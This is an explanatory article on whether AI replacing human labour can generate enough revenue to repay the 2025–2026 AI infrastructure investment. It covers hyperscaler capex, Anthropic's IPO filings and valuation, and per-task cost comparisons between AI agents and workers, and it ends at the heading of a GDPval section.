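# Can replacing workers with AI pay for the AI investment boom?

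## The claim that AI must replace workers to pay for itself

The AI investment boom is the steep rise in spending on chips, buildings and power supplies for AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Most of the spending comes from a few companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. These five own the largest cloud data centres and are known in the industry as hyperscalers. They build ahead of demand, and later sales should pay for the investment. People disagree about where those sales will come from. One common answer is that firms will pay for AI with money they now spend on workers.

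Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, made this claim on Bloomberg TV on 31 October 2025. Asked whether the investment could pay off without destroying jobs, he said he thought it could not: "to make money you're going to have to replace human labor" (Ma, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, 2025). He also named chatbot fees as a source of income, but he thought the big companies were betting on job replacement because that was where the big money was.

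Within weeks Hinton put it more softly. In a discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders, which Fore (2025) covered in *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right*, he called the sale of cheap substitutes for workers "one of the main sources of money" for the investment. His October statement was that replacement is necessary, so any other way of earning the same revenue would refute it. The softer version could be true even if subscriptions and advertising covered a good part of the cost. Neither version implies that replacing workers would be enough, since AI could displace many people and still lose its investors money.

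The sums involved are the main support for Hinton's claim. Payroll is the largest expense businesses have for getting work done, and the AI investment has become too large to recover from smaller budgets. When he spoke, Bloomberg put the next fiscal year's capital spending by Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon at $420 billion. The four companies now plan to spend over $700 billion in 2026.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

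AI companies use computing power to produce models, which is called training, and to run finished models to answer requests, which is called inference. Sellers usually price inference per token, a piece of text about the length of a short word.

Suppose an insurer spends one dollar on an AI agent to handle claims letters. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. The seller is an application maker, a firm that builds a product around another company's model. It keeps some of the dollar for staff, marketing and profit, and pays the rest to an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains and sells the most advanced models. The split varies by product, but suppose the lab receives 50 cents.

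Actual figures are available for the next step because Anthropic filed a prospectus (an S-1) in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or 48 cents for each dollar of sales. At that rate, 24 cents of the insurer's dollar go to the cloud company that owns the data centre. It would be 48 cents if the insurer bought directly from the lab. The cloud company pays for electricity and staff out of this money, and has to recover the price of the chips and the building from what remains.

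Most of that computing does not serve customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of it went on serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Most of the rest went into research and development. Revenue over the same six months was $16.3 billion, so inference for customers cost less than 19 cents per dollar of sales. Revenue from the current product therefore far exceeds the cost of running it, but it is not yet clear whether it can also cover the cost of the product's successors and of the data centres now under construction.

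The chip maker is last in the chain of payments but gets its money first, because a cloud company buys the chips up front and earns the price back over years by renting them out. This purchase is capital spending, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power equipment. The cloud company's capex is therefore revenue for its suppliers today, even if the insurer never signs up.

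The burden of that capital cost falls very unevenly:

- **The application maker** bears almost none of it, since it buys inference by the token.
- **The lab** has so far bought little equipment. Anthropic's capex for the first half of 2026 was $482 million, because partners such as Microsoft normally pay for the chips and other gear that make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. This is starting to change. Anthropic now plans to set up data centres of its own, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).
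- **The cloud company**, or a developer that leases to it, owns the assets and carries them on its balance sheet. Its lenders share the risk.
- **The chip maker** has already made its sale. If demand disappoints, it loses future orders.

Low capex does not remove the lab's financial risk, however, because the lab has committed to renting computing capacity. Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due within twelve months and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Some of the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay even for capacity it does not use. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) stressed the mismatch between these commitments and customers' freedom to leave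 at any time.

The cloud companies in turn depend on these promises. Global Data Center Hub (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the tenant's promise to pay allows the owners to finance the buildings. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion of orders on the major cloud providers' books, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. A shortfall at these two labs would therefore quickly affect the hyperscalers, and then the bondholders. Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

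### The sums, and the wage bill beside them

Amazon plans capex of about $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720–740 billion. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounts for the growth. The Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* has a longer series, based on purchases of property and equipment in company filings, that also includes Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. In that series, quarterly spending rises from about $15 billion at the start of 2019 to about $156 billion at the start of 2026.

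Capex covers only what the companies have already bought or will buy this year, but they have also signed contracts for later years. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had commitments of more than $3 trillion by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Future lease payments make up $1.3 trillion and other purchases $1.9 trillion. Alphabet alone has committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure of a year before. The total is a rough measure of these commitments. It includes some consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, it leaves out existing leases and debt, and some of the payments stretch over 30 years. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley, counting a different group of seven companies, also arrived at roughly $3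 trillion of commitments that do not yet appear on balance sheets. The two counts overlap heavily, so adding them together would count many commitments twice.

AI labs usually quote annualized revenue, which scales the sales of a recent month or quarter up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, based on 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. Its recorded revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, which by its own account was more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. Four such quarters would make $68 billion, and the gap between that and $81 billion reflects how fast sales were still growing. Annualized revenue measures the current rate of sales, and customers who pay by use can cut their spending the next month.

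*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion of annualized revenue, the same as two months earlier and some 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders said customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI points to advertising and cybersecurity as new sources of sales. Advertising revenue, at least, does not depend on replacing workers.

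Together the two labs sell at a pace of about $131 billion a year. That figure leaves out AI sales by Microsoft, Google and the application makers, but adding up every company's sales would count the insurer's dollar three times, once at each company it passes through.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis put the compensation of employees at about $15 trillion in 2024, including wages, salaries and what employers pay towards benefits and social insurance. The labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers, was therefore a little over half. The International Labour Organization estimates that the global labour share, including the earnings of the self-employed, is also slightly more than half. World output is around $110 trillion, so total pay worldwide is somewhere between $55 trillion and $60 trillion. These are round numbers, good enough for comparing orders of magnitude.

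| | Amount | Compared with one year of US pay | Compared with one year of world pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic | about $131 billion | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 2026 capex, four companies | $720–740 billion | 5% | 1.3% |
| Commitments, five companies | about $3.2 trillion | 21% | 5–6% |

The last row compares many years of payments with a single year of pay, so it overstates the burden. Even so, the table shows why the payroll account appeals to investors. A few per cent of the world's pay each year would cover capex at the 2026 rate. AI sales are still far below that level, since the two leading labs' worldwide sales come to less than one cent for each dollar of American pay. The revenue the investment requires depends on how long the equipment lasts and what return investors expect. No seller could capture the whole wage bill, because much of it pays for work that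 software cannot do.

### The chain of conditions

The payroll account starts from a premise, that the money has to come out of what firms spend on workers. For the investment to pay off in that way, five further things have to hold:

1. Agents must do the work for less than workers do, counting the cost of checking and correcting it.
2. Firms must actually cut payroll, or avoid hiring they would otherwise have done. An hour saved that stays on the payroll frees no money.
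3. AI sellers must keep enough of the saving as revenue.
4. The customers of all these firms must still have buyers, even though some of those buyers have lost their pay.
5. All this must happen before the equipment wears out.

Lower prices for AI agents help meet the first condition but make the third harder to meet. If a worker costs an employer $100,000 a year and an agent does the same work for $30,000, the employer saves $70,000 and AI sellers collect 30% of what the worker cost. If competition between labs then pushes the price down to $5,000, the employer has a much stronger reason to replace the worker, but sellers need six such jobs to earn what one brought in before.

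The fifth condition is stricter than the long contracts suggest. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, which implies leases of about five years. A data centre that doesn't find customers until year eight will need a second set of chips to serve them.

The premise itself may also be false. A firm can buy AI, keep every worker and still profit if it produces more. For example, if a team uses $50,000 worth of AI a year and brings in an extra $100,000 after all other costs, the firm can pay for the AI out of the new income. The AI seller receives the same $50,000 it would have received if the firm had cut half a post to pay for the AI. Enough revenue of this kind would refute Hinton's October statement, whether or not the five conditions are met.

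In a speech in February 2026, Wells reports, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described one possible future in which AI spreads widely and displaces few workers, another in which it spreads fast and many lose their jobs, and a third in which few firms adopt it and the investments fail. Hinton's claim implies that the first future could not pay for the boom. Economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford sees the potential for massive gains, while Daron Acemoglu of MIT argued in 2024 that it was hard to see how the tasks AI was then expected to perform would produce very large gains for the whole economy. If Acemoglu's doubt still holds for today's much more capable agents, it weakens the case that AI can pay for the boom, whether or not it replaces workers. Doing the same work with a cheaper agent is also a productivity gain, so if AI raises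 productivity only slightly, it also saves little on wages.

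## How much revenue the investment needs

Required revenue is the sales an investment must bring in to cover its cost and a stated return. The calculation resembles that for a mortgage, which a borrower repays with interest in equal yearly sums. A data centre must earn its owner a similar sum each year, enough to cover the cost and the return before the equipment wears out.

This yearly sum is the capital charge. It depends on the amount invested (I), the cost of capital (r), which is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect, and the number of years the equipment stays useful (n). At a cost of capital of 10%, $110 received a year from now is worth $100 today, so a payment A received after t years is worth A / (1 + r)^t. Setting the value of n yearly payments equal to the investment and solving for A gives:

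A = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years, with a 10% annual return to investors, the capital charge is $264 billion a year. Of that, $200 billion is the purchase price divided by five, and the other $64 billion is the investors' return. The owner also has to pay for electricity, staff and repairs. If these running costs take 40% of revenue, the remaining 60% has to cover the capital charge, so required revenue is $264 billion / 0.6, or $440 billion a year. If the equipment lasts eight years, the charge falls to about $187 billion and required revenue to $312 billion.

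The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case, for $1 trillion invested | Yearly capital charge | Required revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Base: 5 years, 10%, running costs 40% | $264 billion | $440 billion |
| Life of 3 years | $402 billion | $670 billion |
| Life of 8 years | $187 billion | $312 billion |
| Cost of capital 5% | $231 billion | $385 billion |
| Cost of capital 15% | $298 billion | $497 billion |
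| Running costs 20% | $264 billion | $330 billion |
| Running costs 60% | $264 billion | $659 billion |

Over these ranges, the lifetime of the assets has the largest effect on required revenue, followed closely by running costs. The cost of capital matters much less. Because the assets' life is so short, most of the charge repays the original investment, so even halving the cost of capital cuts required revenue by only an eighth.

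A data centre has both short-lived and long-lived parts. If chips and other equipment make up 80% of the cost and last five years, and the building lasts twenty, each trillion dollars invested requires about $390 billion in revenue a year. That is slightly less than in the base case, and the equipment still accounts for most of it.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. At the base-case rate, that spending would need about $320 billion of revenue a year for five years. Each later year's purchases would need additional revenue, so if spending stayed at the 2026 level, five years' worth of equipment would eventually be in use at once and would need about $1.6 trillion of revenue a year. This is why published estimates run into the trillions even though no company spends that much in a year.

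These revenues go to the owners of the data centres, and the AI labs' customers have to spend more than that. If the labs spend 48 cents of each dollar of sales on computing, as Anthropic does, they would need about $920 billion in sales to pay the cloud companies $440 billion. They would need less if the cloud companies use some of the equipment for products they sell themselves.

### Six firms and $1.2 trillion

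In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), economists Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden, and Ryan Cummings estimate that six companies have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. The six are Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI and rents computing power to Anthropic.

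They use a discounted cash flow model to find the revenue that would justify each year's capex. In the break-even case, they discount at each firm's weighted average cost of capital, which blends the returns its lenders and shareholders require, so breaking even already includes a normal return for investors. In the more demanding case, AI has to earn as much as the firms' existing businesses, which are among the most profitable in the world.

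| What the revenue has to justify | Period | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending since 2024 | next six years | $2.4 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| AI spending since 2024 | next year alone | $520 billion | $850 billion |
| Forecast spending to 2030 included | next ten years | $13.1 trillion | $18.7 trillion |

For the first row, the formula shows that $1.2 trillion at 10% over six years, with running costs at 40% of revenue, requires about $460 billion in revenue a year, or $2.8 trillion in all. That falls within their range, so the result does not depend on unusual assumptions in the model. A much lower figure would require longer-lived equipment or lower running costs.

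Next year, the six firms would need three to four and a half times the AI revenue that Bernstein and Cummings think they made this year. That multiple implies current AI revenue of about $180 billion. The last row is based on the firms spending $5.7 trillion between 2026 and 2030. To break even on that, they would need about as much revenue from AI over the next ten years as they earned from all their businesses over the past ten.

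Two of their other comparisons deserve less weight. 

The first is the gap of about $1 trillion between spending and revenue so far. Nobody expects a five-year asset to pay for itself in its first year or two, so it is better to compare revenue with what the equipment should have earned by now. By the formula, $1.2 trillion of five-year equipment should bring in about $530 billion a year. If the average dollar of equipment has been in use for a year, the firms have earned about half of what they should have. If the average is six months, which is possible because spending has risen so steeply and data centres take time to build, they are roughly on schedule.

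The six-year revenue totals are easier to defend than the statement that AI revenue must grow 13 to 45 times in six years, depending on how the revenue flows in. Thirteen times the current $180 billion is about $2.3 trillion in a single year, almost the whole six-year sum needed to break even. Spread evenly, the totals come to $400–630 billion a year, or two to three and a half times current revenue.

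The ten-year figure also depends on firms spending as much as forecast. If sales disappoint, they can cancel some of that spending, which would reduce the revenue they need, though contracts they have already signed limit how much they can cancel.

### What counts as AI revenue

The $277 billion is an estimate, because the companies do not publish comparable figures for AI. Bernstein and Cummings try to count incremental revenue, meaning sales the firms would not have made without AI. This is fairly simple when a customer rents AI chips from Microsoft, but much harder at Meta, which uses AI to choose the posts and advertisements people see. If better targeting brings in another $10 billion, Meta reports it as advertising revenue, even though it came from AI. Leaving out such gains makes the investment look worse than it is, but counting them too loosely credits AI with growth that would have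 happened anyway.

*A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, a follow-up by Bernstein and Cummings (2026), discusses estimates collected by Callum Williams of *The Economist* that AI must bring in an additional $2.4–3.0 trillion of revenue a year by 2030. That is five to six times what firms now make on the broadest assumptions, which implies current revenue of about $500 billion, nearly three times the $180 billion implied by Bernstein and Cummings's own September figures. Estimates of current revenue therefore differ much more than estimates of the target. The close agreement on the target is some reassurance, but analysts who start from similar spending forecasts should get similar targets.

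Circular revenue complicates the count further. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, which uses the money to rent the cloud company's computers. The cloud company records $10 billion of revenue, so its AI business seems to be paying off, but the cash was its own and no outside customer has paid for anything yet. It also holds shares in the lab, which may become valuable. Bernstein and Cummings point out that without such revenue, the firms would have even more left to earn.

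Anthropic has many ties of this kind. Amazon and Google stood to own more than a quarter of the company after its share sale, according to *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026). In November, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip maker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares (Anthropic, 2026). Several of these companies supply the chips or data centres that Anthropic pays for.

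Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026). Most of this revenue need not be circular, since an insurer that buys Anthropic's models through Amazon, for example, is still an outside customer. The concern is sales to the investors themselves.

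The problem is less serious for a lab whose customers pay enough to cover its computing bill. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. So its customers' payments could have covered all the computing it used in that period without money from investors. When a lab spends more cash than its customers provide, investors pay part of the rent that cloud companies report as AI revenue.

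### A rising target, and the case that firms can reach it

In a widely quoted estimate from its *Technology Report 2025*, the consultancy Bain expected the world to need about $500 billion of data centre investment a year by 2030. Successful cloud companies have typically earned about four dollars of revenue for each dollar of yearly capital spending, so Bain concluded that the industry would need $2 trillion of revenue a year. It could find only $1.2 trillion, which left a shortfall of $800 billion. The $1.2 trillion already included savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research. Much of the cost in these areas is pay, so the shortfall remained even after Bain had counted some of the payroll savings that are supposed to fund the investment.

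A year later, Bain raised its estimate of the required revenue to $6 trillion a year by 2031 (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*). The ratio of revenue to spending is again four to one, so higher spending accounts for the whole increase. Udinmwen adds that productivity gains in ordinary companies would not cover the sum and that the industry would need businesses that barely exist today. Cooter (2026), in *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*, mentions robots and self-driving cars as examples.

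Bain's four-to-one ratio of revenue to capex is well above the minimum needed to repay investors. It describes what good cloud businesses have earned in the past. In the formula's base case, where spending is constant from year to year, each dollar of yearly capex needs only $2.20 of revenue. A result between the two would disappoint shareholders who are used to cloud profits, but the investment would still have paid for itself.

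Some analysts think the returns will be sound. In September 2025 Deutsche Bank argued that robust earnings supported the boom and that share valuations were more conservative than in the dotcom era, as Fortune (2025) reported. Earnings do differ from the dotcom years, since most of the big spenders have large profits from other businesses. Those profits mean the companies can survive a bad investment, but they are little evidence that this one is good.

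Anthropic's customer figures are more direct evidence. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. Ten times that spending would still be under 1% of their costs. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much as they did then.

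Whether AI revenue is growing fast enough depends on which recent growth figure one extrapolates. According to Bernstein and Cummings, it must reach 3 to 4.5 times its current level in the next year. Anthropic's recorded revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and four such quarters would multiply it by 4.7. But its annualized revenue rose only from $65 billion in July to about $80 billion in October, and a year at that pace would multiply it by 2.3. Only the first rate would be enough. OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat over October and November, so the industry as a whole is probably growing more slowly than Anthropic.

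Companies may also have reasons to invest even if they expect poor returns. Research Affiliates, an investment firm, argues that a hyperscaler may lose more strategically by investing too little than it would lose financially by investing too much. A search company that falls behind in AI, for example, could lose its existing business. If so, heavy spending by well-informed companies is weaker evidence of future revenue than usual, because they are spending partly to protect the business they already have.

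### What Anthropic's share price requires

Shareholders also need a company to reach a certain future revenue, which the same kind of calculation can estimate from the share price. Anthropic is the best case because it has published accounts and its shares now trade. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. In *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) worked out what those investors had to believe.

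The calculation uses free cash flow, the cash left after a company pays its running costs, taxes and capital spending. Rolfes assumes that shareholders want a 12% annual return and that free cash flow grows 3% a year after 2030.

1. If shareholders receive nothing before then, $965 billion has to grow at 12% for four years, to about $1.52 trillion.
2. A company whose free cash flow grows 3% a year for ever is worth next year's free cash flow divided by 0.09, the difference between 12% and 3%. To be worth $1.52 trillion at the end of 2030, it needs about $137 billion in 2031, or $133 billion in 2030. Rolfes gives a range of $120–135 billion.
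3. If free cash flow is 30–35% of revenue, Anthropic needs revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030.

Rolfes thinks such cash margins are possible if gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 40–50%. Below 35%, Rolfes estimates, Anthropic would be worth only $180–290 billion. Rolfes rated Anthropic the best AI company nearing a stock market listing, but in the note's base case it had revenue of $250–350 billion in 2030 and was worth $550–875 billion, less than the valuation investors had just paid.

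In November Anthropic offered shares to the public at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The valuation this implies depends on which shares one counts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) multiplied the range by the 13.1 billion shares due to exist after the offering and got $916 billion to $1.02 trillion, close to the May valuation. But Anthropic has also promised its staff many options and share awards, whose holders will own part of any future profit. Nolan's *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (2026) uses a wider count, which is more relevant to a buyer.

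Strong demand let Anthropic set the final price at $83. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Within four trading days they had closed below the offer price (Faisal, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, 2026). They have since recovered, closing at $91.88 on 4 December (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026). That price values the company at about $1.2 trillion on existing shares and about $1.65 trillion on the wider count.

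The next table scales Rolfes's figures in proportion to each valuation. The results include no adjustment for the few months between May and December, which would lower the later rows by about 6%, and no credit for the cash Anthropic holds.

| Price | Valuation | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May funding round | $965 billion | $120–135 billion | $345–450 billion |
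| Offer range, existing shares | $916 billion–$1.02 trillion | $115–145 billion | $325–475 billion |
| Offer range, wider count | $1.26–1.4 trillion | $155–195 billion | $450–650 billion |
| 4 December close, wider count | about $1.65 trillion | $205–230 billion | $590–770 billion |

On the wider count, someone who bought within the offer range needs Anthropic's revenue to reach five and a half to eight times its current annualized $81 billion by 2030. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes company forecasts of roughly $195 billion in revenue for 2028. If Anthropic hits that figure, its revenue still has to more than double in the following two years.

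The buyer also needs much better margins. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and some charitable costs, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Free cash flow of 30–35% of revenue would be at least twice the third-quarter margin. Anthropic blames the fall on expensive short-term computing contracts, which it expects to replace with cheaper long-term ones. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and cheaper computing contracts would not recover that revenue.

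A company can need more revenue to justify its valuation than to justify what it has spent on equipment, because its share price reflects all the profits buyers expect, including profits from products and data centres that do not exist yet. Anthropic had raised about $130 billion before it went public, but shareholders who buy at a valuation of $1.4 trillion want a return on the whole $1.4 trillion.

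Each sale also has to cover both requirements. Anthropic's rent includes the capital charge on the chips, and it has to pay that rent before its own shareholders get anything. Suppose revenue reaches $300 billion in 2030, in the middle of Rolfes's base case, and half of it goes on computing. The cloud companies would receive $150 billion a year from Anthropic, which might well repay what they spent on its data centres, but people who bought Anthropic shares at the December price would probably have lost a good deal of money.

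## What an AI agent costs compared with a worker

Customers who want to replace workers will pay for AI only if it makes the work cheaper. Running an agent may cost a few dollars for a task that takes a skilled person half a day, but someone usually has to check the result, and someone has to redo the task if the agent fails. This labor often costs much more than running the agent.

### The cost of one finished task

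A worker's cost for a task is the hours it takes multiplied by the loaded hourly wage, which is pay plus benefits, payroll taxes and overheads. At a loaded wage of $60 an hour, a four-hour task costs $240.

Now suppose the firm gives the task to an agent first. A person reviews the result, and redoes the whole task if the result is not good enough. The expected cost is:

Cost with an agent = running cost + human review + (1 − success rate) × cost of a person redoing the task + share of set-up cost + expected cost of uncaught errors

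The table compares a four-hour task that is quick to check with one that is slow to check. It leaves out the costs of uncaught errors and of set-up, which includes connecting the agent to the firm's systems and testing it there.

| | Quick to check, 70% success | Slow to check, 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $8 | $8 |
| Human review | $30 (half an hour) | $120 (two hours) |
| Redoing failed tasks | $72 (30% of $240) | $120 (50% of $240) |
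| **Total** | **$110** | **$248** |
| Compared with a worker at $240 | saves $130 | costs $8 more |

The agent in the second column gets half its tasks right and costs $8 to run, but using it would still cost the firm more than having the worker do everything. Even if the AI were free, the total would be $240, the same as the worker costs.

In both columns, the success rate and review time affect the cost more than token prices do. In the first column, halving the price of tokens saves $4 a task, while raising the success rate from 70% to 80% saves $24 and cutting the review to 15 minutes saves $15. A model that costs twice as much to run is worth the extra $8 if it raises the success rate by more than 3.3 percentage points.

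Trying the agent first saves money when running it and reviewing its work cost less than the success rate times the worker's cost. The agent therefore needs to succeed only 16% of the time in the first case, but 53% in the second. A firm can profit from a fairly unreliable agent if failures are quick to spot, as they often are with software that has to pass automatic tests. The agent has to be more reliable for work such as legal opinions, which may take nearly as long to check as to write.

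The formula overstates the agent's cost when a failed attempt is still partly usable. If a person can repair each failure in the second case in one hour instead of starting again, the total falls from $248 to $158.

The table omits set-up and errors, both of which raise the agent's cost. A set-up cost of $20,000 adds $20 to each task if the firm has a thousand of them, but $200 if it has only a hundred, which is more than the saving in the first column. If the reviewer misses a mistake in one task out of fifty and each missed mistake costs $5,000, errors add an expected $100 to each task. Workers also make mistakes, and many firms already have a manager review their output, so a fair comparison counts only the additional errors and review that come with using the agent.

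A firm can lower the cost per task by reviewing only some of an agent's work. Suppose an agent gets 95% of tasks right, and each task costs $50 with a full review that catches every mistake. If the reviewer checks only one task in ten, the cost falls to about $12 per task, but 4.5% of tasks go out with a mistake. Spot checks are then cheaper if the average mistake costs the firm less than about $840, which may well be true of product descriptions but probably not of drug doses.

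### When tokens are the larger cost

An $8 run is realistic at current prices. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Cached input, meaning text the model has already processed, costs only $0.40 per million tokens. This discount matters because an agent works in steps, such as opening a file or running a search, and the model rereads the whole history of the run at each step.

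Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, including 600 that the model writes. Over 100 steps, the model reads about 10 million tokens, nearly all of them cached. The cached tokens cost $4, the new input $1.60 and the output $2.40, for a total of $8.

With 400 steps, the history is on average four times as long and the model reads it four times as often. Cached reading then costs 16 times as much, or $64, and the other two items cost four times as much, or $16. The run now costs $80. If a second agent of the same kind checks the first one's work, the AI bill reaches $160, and the total for the quick-to-check task becomes:

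$160 + $30 + $72 = $262

The firm would now pay $22 more than the worker costs. Halving the price of tokens would save $80, while an agent that never failed would save $72. For long runs with several agents, token prices matter as much as reliability. Software can slow the growth in token use by summarising the history during the run, but the summary may lose details that the agent needs later.

Anthropic's prices suggest that this repeated reading is a large part of what customers pay for. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fable 5.1 sucht Lücken, Astra wird eingehegt*, compared the prices of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The only difference was the price of cached reading, which fell 75%, from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. Yet Anthropic advertised total costs about 25% lower, and up to 45% lower for work that relies heavily on agents. If customers use as many tokens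 as before, those savings imply that cached reading made up about a third of a typical bill and up to 60% of a heavy agent user's.

### Why the bill can rise while prices fall

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to *Economic impact of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. The estimate is based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In a recent example, OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matches the earlier GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index at about 15% of the cost per task.

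But few firms keep buying the same performance for the same tasks. As agents improve, firms give them longer assignments, which take more steps, and run several agents at once. If token prices fell by 90% while a firm moved from the $8 run to the two-agent $160 run, its AI cost per task would double to $16.

Firms also move up to better models. The 13-fold fall applies to a fixed level of performance, so a firm that always buys the best model gets little of it. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both list at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks do not justify the price of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's November model. However, better models can need fewer tokens for the same task, which lowers the cost. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from OpenAI, reports better results on demanding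 tasks with fewer output tokens.

Gartner, a research firm, forecast in 2026 that the cost of inference for a model with a trillion parameters would fall by more than 90% over four years (Rogelberg, 2026, *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee*). Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Epoch AI measured a faster fall, of 92% in a single year. The two figures are compatible because Gartner's is for a model of a given size, while Epoch AI's also includes the savings when a smaller model catches up with a larger one.

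The Gartner forecast covers the cost of running a model, not the price customers pay. It also leaves out how many tokens they will use and how long people will spend checking the output. Even if customers got the full 90% reduction, the cost of the quick-to-check task would fall only from $110 to about $103, while the token-heavy version would fall much further, from $262 to $118.

Two reports from the spring of 2026 led some commentators to conclude that AI already costs more than people. The first, Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now*, quotes Bryan Catanzaro, vice president of applied deep learning at the chip maker Nvidia, as saying that for his team the "cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". But a team can spend more on computing than on pay even if agents don't cost more than people for the same work. Catanzaro's team probably uses much of its computing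 power to train and test models, which no number of extra employees could do by hand, so his remark is little evidence of whether agents cost more than workers in an ordinary office.

The second is about Uber, whose chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had used up its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April. It was therefore spending at least three times the planned rate. Rogelberg adds that Uber had encouraged staff to adopt the tools by using leaderboards, which reward use whether or not it produces anything of value. This is good evidence that AI bills are hard to predict. But a firm can exceed its budget because a tool is wasteful or because it is so useful that everyone wants it, and the report does not give the size of the budget or the value of the code.

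Employers may also find it harder to budget for AI agents than for workers. Salaries are known in advance, while token charges rise with every request and, according to TechSpot, are harder to forecast than ordinary software licences. Flat subscriptions make the bill predictable, but Keith Lee, an AI and finance professor, told Rogelberg that the fees may not cover the cost of serving heavy users. If they don't, a comparison based on today's subscription prices makes agents look cheaper than they can remain. The seller would have to raise the price, limit use or wait for its own costs to fall.

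### GDPval: office tasks with expert judges

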